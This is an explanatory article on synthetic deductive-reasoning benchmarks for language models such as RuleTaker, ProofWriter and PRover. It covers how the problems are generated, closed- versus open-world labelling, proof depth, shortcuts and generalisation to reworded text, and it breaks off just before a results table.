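# Synthetic Rule-and-Fact Reasoning Benchmarks: What They Measure and Whether Results Carry Over to Paraphrased Text

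## Facts, rules and proofs: how these tests work

Synthetic rule-and-fact benchmarks test deductive reasoning in language models. Each problem gives a few invented facts and if-then rules in English, and the model has to judge whether a statement follows from them. A computer program writes the problems, often a hundred thousand at a time, so testers know the right answer to every question and how many steps of deduction it takes. Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) introduced the best-known early example, a set of true-or-false questions called RuleTaker, in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*. The models they trained answered almost perfectly. It is harder to establish whether the models did so by deduction, and one way to test this is to reword the problems while keeping the logic the same.

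### A small theory, worked by hand

Together, the facts and rules of one problem make up its theory. Here is a small one in the RuleTaker style:

- Fact 1: Nora is quiet.
- Fact 2: Nora is cold.
- Fact 3: Omar is cold.
- Rule 1: If someone is quiet then they are kind.
- Rule 2: If someone is kind and cold then they are smart.
- Rule 3: Smart people are green.

A fact gives a property to a named individual. In some theories, a fact can also relate two individuals, as in "The cat chases the dog". A rule has one or more conditions and a conclusion, and it applies to anyone who meets all the conditions. Each sentence comes from a formula, which a template (a fixed sentence pattern) turns into English. Rule 2 comes from is(X, kind) ∧ is(X, cold) → is(X, smart), where X can be anybody and ∧ means "and". RuleTaker has three templates for rules, so rule 2 could also have read "All kind, cold people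 are smart" or "Kind, cold people are smart".

Forward chaining is the simplest way to find everything that follows from a theory. It applies every rule to the known facts, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until a round yields nothing new. In the first round, only rule 1 applies, and it gives "Nora is kind". Rule 2 applies to anyone who is both kind and cold. Nora is now both, so the second round adds "Nora is smart", and the third adds "Nora is green" by rule 3. The fourth round adds nothing, so the procedure stops. Omar is cold, but no rule makes Omar kind, so rule 2 never applies to Omar.

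This small example has two people and five properties, so there are ten positive statements to ask about. The theory contains three of them as facts, three more follow from its facts and rules, and four have no proof. RuleTaker theories are bigger, with up to 16 facts and nine rules, but the possible statements are still finite and a program can check them all.

The proof depth of a statement is the number of chained rule applications in its shallowest proof. "Nora is cold" has depth 0, because it is a given fact. "Nora is kind" has depth 1, "Nora is smart" depth 2 and "Nora is green" depth 3. The word "shallowest" matters here. If the theory also contained the rule "Cold people are green", then "Nora is green" would drop to depth 1, although the longer proof would still be correct. That longer proof looks like this:

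```
Nora is quiet -> rule 1 -> Nora is kind --+


+-> rule 2 -> Nora is smart -> rule 3 -> Nora is green
Nora is cold -----------------------------+
```

*ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) defines a proof as a graph of this kind, with facts and rules alternating along every branch, and its benchmark grades the model's proof as well as its answer. Fact 3 is not in the drawing because the proof does not need it. Irrelevant sentences like this are normal, and much of the task is finding the relevant ones. Clark and colleagues report that in RuleTaker theories of roughly 15 to 20 sentences, typically one to six are critical to a given provable conclusion.

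### Statements without a proof

Forward chaining from the theory derives neither "Omar is smart" nor its negation, so the correct label depends on a convention that the test's designers must choose.

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement without a proof counts as false, so "Omar is smart" is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is unknown because it has neither a proof nor a disproof. Both terms come from database theory. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, gives the example of an airline's records, which list every flight, so anyone who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 between Vancouver and Toulouse may conclude that it does not fly there. Another example is a table showing which of four teachers teach which of three students. The sensible answer to "Who does not teach student B?" is the two teachers with no entry for B. The open-world answer is nobody,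 because the table never states that a teacher does not teach a student. Reiter's point was that the closed-world assumption is convenient but presumes complete knowledge of the domain.

| Statement | Closed-world label | Open-world label | Proof depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora is cold | true | true | 0 |
| Nora is green | true | true | 3 |
| Nora is not green | false | false | 3, for the opposite |
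| Omar is smart | false | unknown | no proof |
| Omar is not smart | true | unknown | no proof |

Whether a test is closed-world or open-world affects how to read its scores. With evenly balanced labels, guessing earns 50% on a closed-world test and 33% on an open-world one. The choice also affects results broken down by depth, because a statement without a proof has no obvious depth. Clark and colleagues assigned such statements the depth at which the search for a proof fails, whereas Tafjord and colleagues put them in a separate row in most of their tables. A "depth 2" row may therefore contain a different mix of questions in the two papers.

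The closed-world convention can also produce contradictions. Suppose a theory contained only "Omar is quiet or Omar is kind". Neither half can be proved, so both would count as false, which contradicts the fact itself. Reiter proved that this cannot happen when every fact is a plain positive statement and every rule leads from positive conditions to a single positive conclusion, as in the Nora theory.

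### Rules with "not" in them

Many generated theories go a little further and allow a negated condition. Add one to the example:

- Rule 4: If someone is cold and not kind then they are rough.

The facts include "Omar is cold" but not "Omar is not kind". Under the closed-world assumption, the second fact isn't needed. The attempt to prove "Omar is kind" fails, which satisfies the rule's "not kind" condition, so "Omar is rough" follows at depth 1. This is called negation as failure. Keith Clark (not the Peter Clark of RuleTaker) formulated it in *Negation as Failure* (1978) as an inference rule that allows not-P to be inferred if every possible proof of P fails. Under the open-world assumption, this step is invalid, and "Omar is rough" would be unknown until somebody added the fact "Omar is not kind".

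Negation as failure complicates forward chaining because the order in which rules are applied now matters. Before the first round, Nora is cold and has not yet been proved kind, so a program that applied rule 4 immediately would wrongly conclude that she is rough. It has to work out everyone who is kind before applying any rule that depends on "not kind". Some theories allow no such order. For example, a theory might contain both "If someone is not kind then they are rough" and "If someone is not rough then they are kind". Applying either rule blocks the other, and the theory doesn't determine which to apply first. The RuleTaker generator works through the rules layer by layer and discards theories with this kind of circular dependency.

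New information can also cancel an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary deduction. Adding the fact "Omar is quiet" makes Omar kind, then smart, then green, and no longer rough.

The convention of treating whatever cannot be proved as false does not always match what a reader would say. Clark and colleagues give the example of a theory whose only sentence is "If my car does not have gas then it is not working". Their model would conclude that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas. Most people would say that they cannot tell. If a model gives that answer, the test counts it as an error in deduction, although the disagreement is about the convention.

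### Why generate the problems at all

Questions about invented facts, such as whether Nora is green, help separate deduction from memory. A right answer to a question about real animals or real chemistry may come entirely from memory. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) made a similar complaint about tests drawn from school science exams. Answering one such question takes several skills at once, including resolving pronouns, deduction and common sense, so a wrong answer does not show which skill was missing.

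Generated problems also have exact labels, because the program that builds the theory derives its consequences, whereas human annotators make mistakes and disagree. The designer can control difficulty directly. RuleTaker's generator makes a random theory, derives everything that follows, and discards the theory if none of its conclusions takes enough steps to prove. Researchers can therefore train a model on proofs of up to three steps and test it on proofs of five. They can also lengthen the proofs once models master the short ones. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) describes the five-step limit of the early benchmarks as shallow and reports failures on simple chains of more than ten steps.

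The same paper replaces English entirely with Prolog, a logic programming language, partly because models may rely on prior knowledge instead of the stated facts. Invented facts reduce that problem but cannot remove it, because words like "cold" and "kind" keep their everyday associations even when they describe a made-up person like Nora.

A subtler weakness is that the program generating the problems can leave a shortcut, a regularity in the data that predicts the answer without deduction. In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) checked for this in their own generated logic problems by training a model that saw only the statement to be judged and none of the premises. It averaged 49.3%, against 34.6% for always giving the most common answer. They reasonably concluded that their problems were not trivial to solve, but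 the gain of about 15 points cannot have come from deduction, since the model saw no premises.

### The single-rule forerunners

Weston and colleagues addressed the exam problem with bAbI, twenty sets of toy questions that each isolate one skill. Task 15, "Basic Deduction", is the direct precursor of the later benchmarks. A typical problem states that sheep are afraid of wolves, that cats are afraid of dogs and that Gertrude is a sheep, then asks what Gertrude is afraid of. With 1,000 training questions, a standard recurrent network of the time got 21% right. The best variants of the researchers' own Memory Network reached 100%, though their training data also marked the relevant sentences.

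The conditional problems of Richardson and colleagues are about as small. One premise is "Dave visited Israel and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia". "Bill visited Russia" follows from it and "Bill didn't visit Russia" contradicts it. If the premise is instead that Dave did not visit Israel, it settles neither statement about Bill, so the right label is "neutral", which corresponds to "unknown" on an open-world test. BERT, a leading language model of that period, averaged 47.3% on six sets of such logic problems after training on the standard inference datasets. Further training on at most 3,000 generated examples per set raised its average to 98.0%. The researchers left open how far a model trained this narrowly would generalise.

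Problems in both tests require only one rule. RuleTaker added chaining and supplied a different set of rules with almost every problem. Clark and colleagues stress the contrast with the rest of bAbI, where the rules are unstated. To answer "Where is Mary?" after "Mary went to the hallway", a model must have learned from its training examples that going to a place puts a person there. That rule never changes, so the model can learn it once and reuse it. In RuleTaker, smart people may be green in one theory and rough in the next, so the model has to use the rules supplied with each problem instead of memorised ones.

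### What a score can support

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, defines *construct validity* as the degree to which a score is evidence for a claim about the ability under study. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers mostly report benchmark results as though the result and the ability were the same thing. A high score on a rule-and-fact test might support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

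The weakest claim is that the model correctly answers problems similar to its training problems. An in-distribution test, which uses new problems from the same generator, is enough to establish this. RuleTaker's headline figure of 99% comes from such a test. No theory appears in both the training and the test data, so the model cannot simply have memorised answers, but both sets share the same vocabulary, sentence patterns and other regularities from the generator.

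A stronger claim is that the model can also solve problems that are generated or worded differently. A test can change one without the other. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) kept the kind of logic fixed and changed only how the program sampled the problems. BERT's accuracy was nearly perfect on problems from the sampling method it had trained on, but dropped significantly on problems from another. Rewording a problem changes its sentences but keeps its logic.

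The strongest claim is that the model uses a valid procedure, which, like forward chaining, gives the right answer for every theory of the given kind. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because a good enough shortcut would score just as well. Clark and colleagues claimed only that their models emulate the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and left open whether to call that reasoning.

Rewording tests are less direct evidence about this last claim than they may seem. A model with a sound procedure for templated sentences could still score lower on paraphrases because it misreads them. A model could also keep its score without deducing anything, if it relies on a shortcut that rewording doesn't affect, such as the number of rules in the theory.

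Results also depend on what the model trained on. Zero-shot transfer is performance on a new kind of text without any training on that kind. Clark and colleagues built ParaRules by having crowdworkers reword RuleTaker-style sentences. The best model trained only on templates scored 66.6% on the reworded problems, where guessing would earn about half. A model that had also trained on other reworded problems scored 98.8%. The higher score shows that a model can learn the reworded style from examples, but it is again close to an in-distribution result. The 66.6% score is the zero-shot result, so it is the relevant one for judging whether skill learned on templates carries over to other wording.

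## RuleTaker: true-or-false questions about generated rules

Clark and colleagues presented RuleTaker at the AI conference IJCAI in 2020. They ran most of their experiments with RoBERTa, a language model with about 355 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* credits RuleTaker and ProofWriter with establishing the basic setup of asking questions about sets of rules and facts.

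Since John McCarthy proposed his "Advice Taker" in 1959, AI researchers have wanted to give a program general knowledge and have it draw conclusions. A conventional theorem prover can do this, but only if somebody first writes the knowledge in formal logic, and in 2020 few programs could reliably translate several sentences of English into logic. Clark and colleagues asked whether a transformer, the type of neural network RoBERTa is, could answer questions directly from the English.

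### From a random theory to a question

For each theory, the generator picks a few names and properties from longer lists, because rules rarely connect unless words recur. Some theories describe people with properties such as "blue" or "rough". Others describe animals, which can also like, chase or eat each other. The generator then writes between one and 16 facts and between one and nine rules at random (the paper's appendix gives a maximum of eight rules). Half of the questions come from theories that may contain "not".

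The rules are less random than the facts. Each has one or two conditions, and later parts of a rule reuse individuals from earlier parts so that the conclusion is related to the conditions. Four out of five rules start with "someone" or "something", and the rest start with a named individual. No rule involves two unspecified individuals, which excludes rules such as "the father of someone's father is their grandfather". Clark and colleagues left these out because they found them hard to put into fluent English, so the need for simple templates also limited the logic.

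The program chooses the questions once it has a theory with deep enough conclusions. Suppose the target depth is 3 and the theory is the one about Nora and Omar, with its first three rules. The program picks one provable statement at each depth from 0 to 3, such as "Nora is smart" at depth 2, and labels it true. It also adds a false question at each depth by negating a statement of that depth, such as "Nora is not smart". It then adds as many questions again about statements without a proof. Half of these are positive, such as "Omar is smart", and count as false. The rest are negated, such as "Omar is not smart", and count as true. A theory with target depth *d* thus supplies up to 4(*d* + 1) questions, or 16 here.

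With this balancing, true and false questions in theories without negation contain "not" equally often, so the word alone does not reveal the answer. The program also draws half of its unproven statements from the conclusions of rules that do not apply. Without these statements, a model could do well by checking only whether any rule mentions the property in question.

The generator applies the templates last. Only rules solely about properties can take the short forms, such as "Smart people are green". Any rule that includes a relation, such as chasing or eating, has to use the "If ... then ..." pattern.

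Clark and colleagues made five datasets of 100,000 questions each, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, and used 70% of each for training. Each dataset has far fewer theories than questions. When Tafjord and colleagues regenerated the data to fix a few errors in the theories with negation, the deepest dataset had 100,030 questions about 4,935 theories, or about 20 questions per theory. According to the documentation of the Allen Institute for AI's *ruletaker* code, the check meant to discard theories with circular negation had missed some of them.

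### Training on shallow questions, testing on deep ones

RoBERTa received the whole theory and one statement as input and produced a single number, which counted as "true" if it was above zero. Clark and colleagues trained a separate model on each dataset. For example, they trained the depth-2 model on questions up to depth 2. They then tested all five models on the same set of questions, which went up to depth 5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

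| Test questions | Depth-0 model | Depth-1 model | Depth-2 model | Depth-3 model | Depth-5 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution test | 100 | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| Full test to depth 5 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 83.9 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Depth 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Depth 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| Depth 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| Depth 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
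| Depth 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| Depth 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

All five models mastered the kind of question they were trained on, but they differed on deeper ones. The depth-2 model got 71.1% right at depth 3 and only 37.2% at depth 5. The depth-3 model got 97.6% right at depth 5, two steps beyond anything in its training. This result is striking because a model that had learned only what one-, two- and three-step proofs look like should have failed on longer ones.

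Models trained on RuleTaker still score about as well. In *Think Deep, Speak Once* (2026), a new type of transformer scored 97.6% after training on only 5,000 RuleTaker questions. Small models, even recent ones, score much lower without such training. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), Huang, Nickell and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on other synthetic proofs, and it scored about 59% to 64% on RuleTaker.

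### False unless stated

The depth-0 model has the strangest results. It scored 20.4% at depth 3 and 11.2% at depth 5, well below the roughly 50% that guessing would get. A score near 50% would have been unsurprising, because the model was trained only on questions it could answer by looking for a statement among the facts.

Clark and colleagues explain that the model had learned to call every statement false unless the theory states it. This always gave the right answer in training, where no question required applying a rule, but it systematically fails on deeper questions. For example, if a rule implies that Nora is smart but no fact states it, the model wrongly calls "Nora is smart" false and "Nora is not smart" true.

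The habit still works for statements that have no proof, and the test contains many of them. The depth of such a statement is the point where the search for a proof fails, and most searches fail early, so most of these statements are in the shallow rows. In the regenerated test, Tafjord and colleagues count about 2,000 provable questions at each depth and 8,000 unprovable ones. If the original test has a similar mix, about 2,400 of its 4,434 depth-1 questions are unprovable, but almost none of its 2,003 depth-5 questions are. A model that always followed the habit would then score about 55% at depth 1, 31% at depth 2, 17% at depth 3 and close to zero at depth 5. The measured scores are a few points higher at depths 1 to 3 and 11 points higher at depth 5, so the habit explains most of the pattern.

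The depth-1 model seems to have learned a similar shortcut, treating everything more than one step away as false. That would explain why it scored 99.0% at depth 1 and 36.8% at depth 2. The depth-3 model clearly did not treat everything beyond its training depth as false.

The same mix of questions makes the depth-5 row weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly every statement in that row is provable or the negation of a provable one, a model could score almost 100% by assuming that every statement can be proved or disproved. The depth-3 model's high accuracy on the shallow rows, which contain the unprovable statements, rules out this strategy. Together, the two results show that the model could tell provable statements from unprovable ones in this data, but not how it did so. A regularity that separates the two groups without any chaining would produce the same scores.

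### Removing one sentence

Clark and colleagues also tested whether the model's answers depended on the right sentences. They called a sentence critical if every proof of the statement uses it. In the Nora theory, "Nora is quiet" is critical to "Nora is green", so deleting it leaves no proof and should change the answer from true to false, while deleting "Omar is cold" should not affect the answer.

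For this test they took the questions about theories without negation and kept the 5,904 whose statements are true and provable. They left out theories with negation because deleting a sentence from one can make a statement true, which complicates the analysis. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each theory, which gave 113,978 altered problems, and ran the depth-5 model on all of them.

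A critical sentence had been removed from 20,746 of these problems. The model had answered the original question correctly in 20,549 of them, so its answer should have flipped to false in all of those, as a theorem prover's would. It flipped in 16,654 (81%), and in the other 3,895 the model still called the statement true although it could no longer be proved. When the removed sentence was irrelevant, the model kept its correct answer more than 99% of the time.

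The paper also reports 96.3% overall accuracy on the altered problems and describes it as largely unchanged from the original 99.4%. That average overstates the model's robustness because about 82% of the deletions were irrelevant. A model that answered "true" to everything would have scored 82% overall without reacting to any deletion. The 81% score on critical deletions is more informative, and Clark and colleagues call it only moderate robustness.

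This figure is surprisingly low, since the altered theories use the same words, templates and kinds of rule as the training data and are only one sentence shorter. One possible explanation is that random theories seldom contain near misses, in which a statement would be provable if one more sentence were present. A model could then do well on the ordinary test by judging roughly whether enough relevant material is present. The experiment does not establish this, but it shows that a model with 99% accuracy on random problems can still get about a fifth of closely related ones wrong. Researchers later developed such edits into deliberate attacks on RuleTaker models.

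Clark and colleagues also used the deletions to find out which sentences an answer depended on. If deleting a sentence changed the model's answer, that sentence was critical about 98% of the time. For more than 70% of the questions, the deletions identified all the critical sentences and no others.

One of the failures among the remaining cases involved the statement "The squirrel is green". Its proof needs two facts, that the lion eats the squirrel and that the lion sees the squirrel. It also needs three rules: anything that eats the squirrel is rough, rough things are young, and if something young sees the squirrel, then the squirrel is green. The model's original answer was correct. Deleting either of two of these five sentences changed the answer, as did deleting one irrelevant rule, but deleting any of the other three had no effect.

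### Birds and circuits

The tests above all used problems from the same generator. Clark and colleagues also tested the model, without further training, on two sets of rules written by people.

The first is a classic logic puzzle about birds that goes back to McCarthy. Birds can fly unless they are abnormal, ostriches are abnormal birds, and wounded birds are abnormal too. The model has to work out which of four individuals can fly. Arthur is a bird that isn't wounded, and nothing in the theory makes it abnormal, so Arthur can fly. Colin can't fly because it is a wounded bird. The puzzle comes in two versions that differ only in whether a bird "can fly" or "is flying", with 40 questions each.

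The second describes electrical circuits. A circuit is complete if it has no switch or if its switch is on. Further rules determine whether a current flows, and whether a bulb glows, a bell rings or a radio plays. The researchers wrote four rulebases of growing complexity, with 5, 6, 11 and 12 rules, and generated different circuits as the facts.

| | Birds1 | Birds2 | Electricity1 | Electricity2 | Electricity3 | Electricity4 |
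|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 40 | 40 | 162 | 180 | 624 | 4,224 |
| Depth-0 model (% correct) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 77.8 | 70.0 | 80.8 | 91.9 |
| Depth-1 model (% correct) | 100 | 100 | 88.9 | 80.0 | 93.9 | 97.5 |
| Depth-2 model (% correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97.2 | 92.8 | 93.6 |
| Depth-3 model (% correct) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 90.5 | 86.0 |
| Depth-5 model (% correct) | 97.5 | 100 | 96.9 | 98.3 | 91.8 | 76.7 |

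Clark and colleagues stress that the depth-5 model scored above 90% on five of the six sets, although all the names, properties and relations were new to it. The models trained on deeper questions clearly outperformed the depth-0 model on the two bird sets and the first two electricity sets.

The order reverses on Electricity4, where the depth-1 model scored 97.5% and the depth-5 model, which had trained on the hardest problems, scored 76.7%. Even the depth-0 model beat the depth-5 model by 15 points. Electricity4 supplies four fifths of all the hand-written questions, so it dominates any pooled score. Over all 5,270 questions, the depth-5 model was right about 80% of the time and the depth-0 model about 89%. This is partly because of the questions themselves. Answering "false" unless a statement is explicitly given is correct for most of them, so a high score on Electricity4 is weak evidence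 of deduction.

Clark and colleagues examined the errors of the models with deeper training. Almost all were on questions about the conclusion of a rule whose conditions were not met, so the correct answer was false. The errors occurred especially when the subject of the conclusion was not the subject of any condition. For example, in a rule that says a bulb glows if a current runs through it, the subject of the condition is the current, but the subject of the conclusion is the bulb. Such questions are very rare in the generated data, and Clark and colleagues suggest that this may have caused the errors.

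Their explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the three easier electricity rulebases contain the same kind of rule and the depth-5 model scored at least 91.8% on all of them. Electricity4 is also the only one with a three-condition rule, and the generator produces rules with at most two conditions. Either way, the errors come from a gap in the training data, which the in-distribution test could not reveal because it had the same gap.

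Two later models also had difficulty with Electricity4. Tafjord and colleagues report 84.8% for PRover, an earlier model that also produced proofs, and 83.3% for a model of their own that generated the answer and proof in a single pass. Their other model, which scored 97.1%, derived one conclusion at a time, added it to the theory, and looked for the answer only when nothing more followed. This suggests that the other two models could handle the individual steps but had difficulty judging a whole chain at once.

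These tests show only indirectly whether results carry over to paraphrased text. People wrote the sentences and the vocabulary is new, but nearly all the rules keep the "If ... then ..." form of the templates. ParaRules was built to test a real change of wording.

### How hard the questions are

To test whether the questions had an easy solution, Clark and colleagues ran DECOMP, a simple model that compares the words of two texts with little regard for their order. It scored 57.8% on the depth-3 dataset and 64.1% on the depth-5 one, and they concluded that the data was not trivially solvable. This test rules out only the shortcuts that a model as weak as DECOMP can find, so RoBERTa could still exploit subtler ones.

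They also tested how much RoBERTa's accuracy depended on its earlier training on ordinary text. They replaced each word in the depth-3 dataset with a random word, using the same replacement throughout, and trained a new model on the result. The sentences became gibberish but kept their logic, so a model could in principle still learn which words meant "if" or "not". RoBERTa scored 83.3% on this version, compared with 99.3% on the English version. ESIM, an older type of network without large-scale training on text, scored 84.2% on the English version.

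The 16-point loss must come from the wording, because nothing else had changed. Knowledge of English evidently made the task easier to learn. But 83.3% is far above chance, so the model could learn much of the task from the arrangement of the words alone. Neither result measures zero-shot transfer, since the model had trained on gibberish before the test.

Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), one of whom helped create RuleTaker, raised a more serious doubt about its difficulty in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*. They pointed out that random theories are mostly easy, even if the language they use can express very hard problems. They converted RuleTaker into satisfiability problems, which ask whether any assignment of true and false makes all the sentences true together, and ran a standard solver on them. The median number of times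 the solver had to guess a value was zero, as was the median number of times it had to backtrack after a wrong guess.

Research on satisfiability shows how to generate harder problems. A random problem almost always has a solution when it has few constraints and almost never does when it has many. The hard problems lie in between, where about half have a solution and surface features reveal little about the answer. Richardson and Sabharwal sampled problems from this region and wrote them as RuleTaker-style theories of comparable size. RoBERTa, trained on ordinary RuleTaker data, scored 98.7% on the standard test but 59.6% on the harder theories, where always giving the most common answer would score 50%. T5, another language model, fell from 97.5% to 57.7%.

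This shows that RuleTaker scores do not carry over to everything that can be written in RuleTaker's English. Even a flawless forward chainer could fail some of the harder satisfiability problems, because they can require assuming something and following it to a contradiction, which forward chaining never does. The result therefore does not quite show that the models failed at the task they had learned. Training on harder problems helped. In a separate set of if-then puzzles sampled in the same way, T5 averaged 93.4% on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped to near chance on the hardest puzzles with 50 variables, about four times as many as it had seen in training.

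### An emulated reasoner

Clark and colleagues claimed only to emulate a formal reasoner, and called the result a limited "soft theorem prover". They imagined it as an assistant that proposes likely conclusions for a real theorem prover to verify. Verifying a conclusion is often easier than finding a proof from scratch.

To show what happens when the rules change, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson give an example on the dataset's web page in which metals conduct electricity, insulators do not, and nails are made of iron. If a rule makes iron a metal, the model answers that nails conduct electricity. If the rule makes iron an insulator instead, the model answers that they don't, which is the opposite of what knowledge of real nails would suggest. This is a single example, and the paper calls a similar one anecdotal.

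The RuleTaker experiments left many cases untested, including rules with "or" in the conclusion, theories that contradict themselves, and theories in formal notation instead of English. Statements such as "Most birds fly" are harder to include because they have no agreed formal meaning from which a program could generate correct labels.

Clark and colleagues also saw a conflict between wanting such a model's conclusions to follow strictly from the sentences supplied and wanting it to cope with loose phrasing and small gaps. Given only that buildings have roofs, people will readily conclude that a house has a roof, but a strict reasoner must first be told that houses are buildings. Once people reword the rules freely, the correct label can depend on how much of this looseness the test allows.

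## ProofWriter: grading the proof as well as the answer

RuleTaker's main scores count only correct answers, and a model can get about half of them right by guessing. A proof is much harder to guess, because the model has to pick the right facts and rules from the theory and connect them correctly. The RuleTaker data already contained proofs, but Clark and colleagues did not train their models to produce them. Saha, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) were the first to do so, in *PROVER*. Tafjord and colleagues followed with ProofWriter, which is the name of both a corrected dataset and the models they trained on it.

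### How the dataset stores a proof

A fact in a ProofWriter proof is stated in the theory, derived in an earlier step, or held true only because its opposite has no proof (negation as failure). In the proof that Omar is rough, for example, the theory states "Omar is cold", while "Omar is not kind" holds by negation as failure.

Language models write text, so Tafjord and colleagues turned each proof graph into a line of symbols. One of their examples asks whether Charlie is quiet. Five sentences of its theory matter:

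- Rule 18: If someone is big and young then they are quiet.
- Rule 12: Kind people are young.
- Rule 11: If someone is blue then they are kind.
- Fact 5: Charlie is big.
- Fact 16: Charlie is blue.

The proof looks like this:

```
# rule18%conc1 & fact5 # rule12%conc2 # rule11%conc3 fact16
```

Each operator stands before the things it applies to. The sign "#" introduces a rule, followed by whatever satisfies the rule's conditions. "%" attaches a conclusion to its rule, and "&" joins two conditions. A key after the proof spells out the three conclusions. The line is easiest to read from the right:

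1. `# rule11%conc3 fact16`: Charlie is blue, so rule 11 gives conc3, "Charlie is kind".
2. `# rule12%conc2`: Charlie is kind, so rule 12 gives conc2, "Charlie is young".
3. `& fact5`: this joins "Charlie is big" to "Charlie is young", because rule 18 needs both.
4. `# rule18%conc1`: rule 18 gives conc1, "Charlie is quiet".

This proof has depth 3. The proof of a stated fact is just the fact's label, and the model has to write "None" for a statement without a proof.

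A depth-5 proof from the same paper concludes that a lion is not nice. The tiger chases the lion, so the tiger is big, so it visits the dog. Because the tiger chases the lion and visits the dog, it also chases the dog, so it is not red. The lion visits the tiger, and the tiger is not red, so the lion is not nice. The proof uses five rules and two facts, and it uses one of the facts twice.

The dataset stores every correct proof of each provable question, since a model may find a different proof from the one the researchers had in mind. Some questions have over 3,000. The number can grow quickly because alternatives multiply. For example, if a rule has two conditions and each has ten proofs, the conclusion has a hundred. Such cases are rare, however. Saha, Yadav and Bansal (2021), in *multiPRover*, counted the proofs in the original RuleTaker data with questions up to depth 5 and found that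 87% of questions have only one. The share with several proofs is higher for deep questions, at 23.1% for those at depth 5.

A proof gets full credit if its facts, rules and connections exactly match any stored proof. Otherwise it gets no credit, even if its only fault is one unnecessary fact. "None" counts as a correct proof when no proof exists. About half of the test questions need only "None" or the label of a single fact, which inflates the overall proof scores, so the rows for deeper questions are more informative.

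The proofs refer to sentences by label, so the grading does not depend on how the sentences are worded. A ProofWriter model trained partly on reworded problems got 98.5% of proofs right on ParaRules, although that is again close to an in-distribution result.

### Repairs and an open-world version

Tafjord and colleagues found three faults in the RuleTaker theories with negation:

- Some theories contained negative facts, such as "Bob is not red", or rules with negative conclusions. These are redundant under the closed-world assumption, and Datalog, the logic language on which the dataset rests, does not allow them.
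- Some rules had a negated condition about an unspecified person, such as "If someone is not blue then Bob is happy". Datalog forbids these as well, because applying such a rule requires knowing who "someone" could be, and that depends on the theory as a whole.
- Some theories had circular negation, which the generator's check had missed.

They regenerated the theories without these faults and also made an open-world version with equal numbers of true, false and unknown answers. The open-world theories keep negative facts and negative conclusions, because without them "Bob is red" could never be false, only unknown.

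The open-world version also makes proofs easier to check. Every branch starts from a sentence in the theory, so a checker can verify each step separately. Under the closed-world assumption, confirming "Omar is not kind" means searching the whole theory to make sure nothing proves that Omar is kind.

### Three ways to produce a proof

PRover, the model of Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, selects a proof from the sentences in the theory. Like the RuleTaker models, it is built on RoBERTa. One part of the model predicts the answer, a second estimates how likely each fact and rule is to belong to the proof, and a third does the same for every possible connection between them. A conventional optimisation program then chooses the highest-scoring set of connections that satisfies the constraints on a valid proof. For example, no connection can run from one fact to another, and all the chosen facts and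 rules must be linked in a single graph. Without these constraints in training and testing, overall proof accuracy fell from 87.1% to 81.9%.

Unlike ProofWriter's proofs, PRover's leave out the intermediate conclusions and use a single node for everything that holds by negation as failure, so a reader can't tell which unproved statement a rule relied on. PRover's answer predictor also doesn't receive the finished proof.

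The all-at-once version of ProofWriter generates the answer and the whole proof in a single output. It uses T5, a language model that turns one text into another, with 11 billion parameters in the main experiments. The model generates the answer before the proof, so the answer cannot depend on the written proof.

For the iterative version, Tafjord and colleagues trained T5 to read a theory and write one conclusion that follows by a single rule, together with its one-step proof. A program adds that conclusion to the theory and runs the model again, until the model writes "None". The program then looks for the question or its negation among the conclusions and joins the one-step proofs together. This is forward chaining with a language model applying the rules. It is slow because it derives every conclusion, including those the question doesn't need, and the growing theory can exceed T5's input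 limit.

Tafjord and colleagues compared PRover with the all-at-once ProofWriter model on the original closed-world data, with both models trained on questions up to depth 5. To make the comparison fair, they ignored ProofWriter's intermediate conclusions when grading. The table shows the percentage correct.

| Depth | PRover, answers | ProofWriter, answers | PRover, proofs | ProofWriter, proofs |
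|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 84.8 | 97.3 |
| 3 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 80.5 | 94.4 |
| 4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 72.4 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 86.4 |

The two models are indistinguishable by answer accuracy, but their proof accuracy differs by 21 points at depth 5. It is hard to say how much of this gap comes from the design, since T5 had about 30 times as many parameters as RoBERTa.

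Saha, Ghosh and colleagues were reassured that PRover's answer was almost always right when its proof was right. I don't think we learn much from this, because the answer was almost always right anyway. We learn more from the cases where the answer is right but the proof is wrong, which make up about a third of PRover's results at depth 5.

### Right answers with wrong proofs

The gap is much larger when the proofs are longer than any in training. Tafjord and colleagues trained both versions of ProofWriter on theories with questions up to depth 3 and tested them up to depth 5. These are the open-world results, again as percentages.

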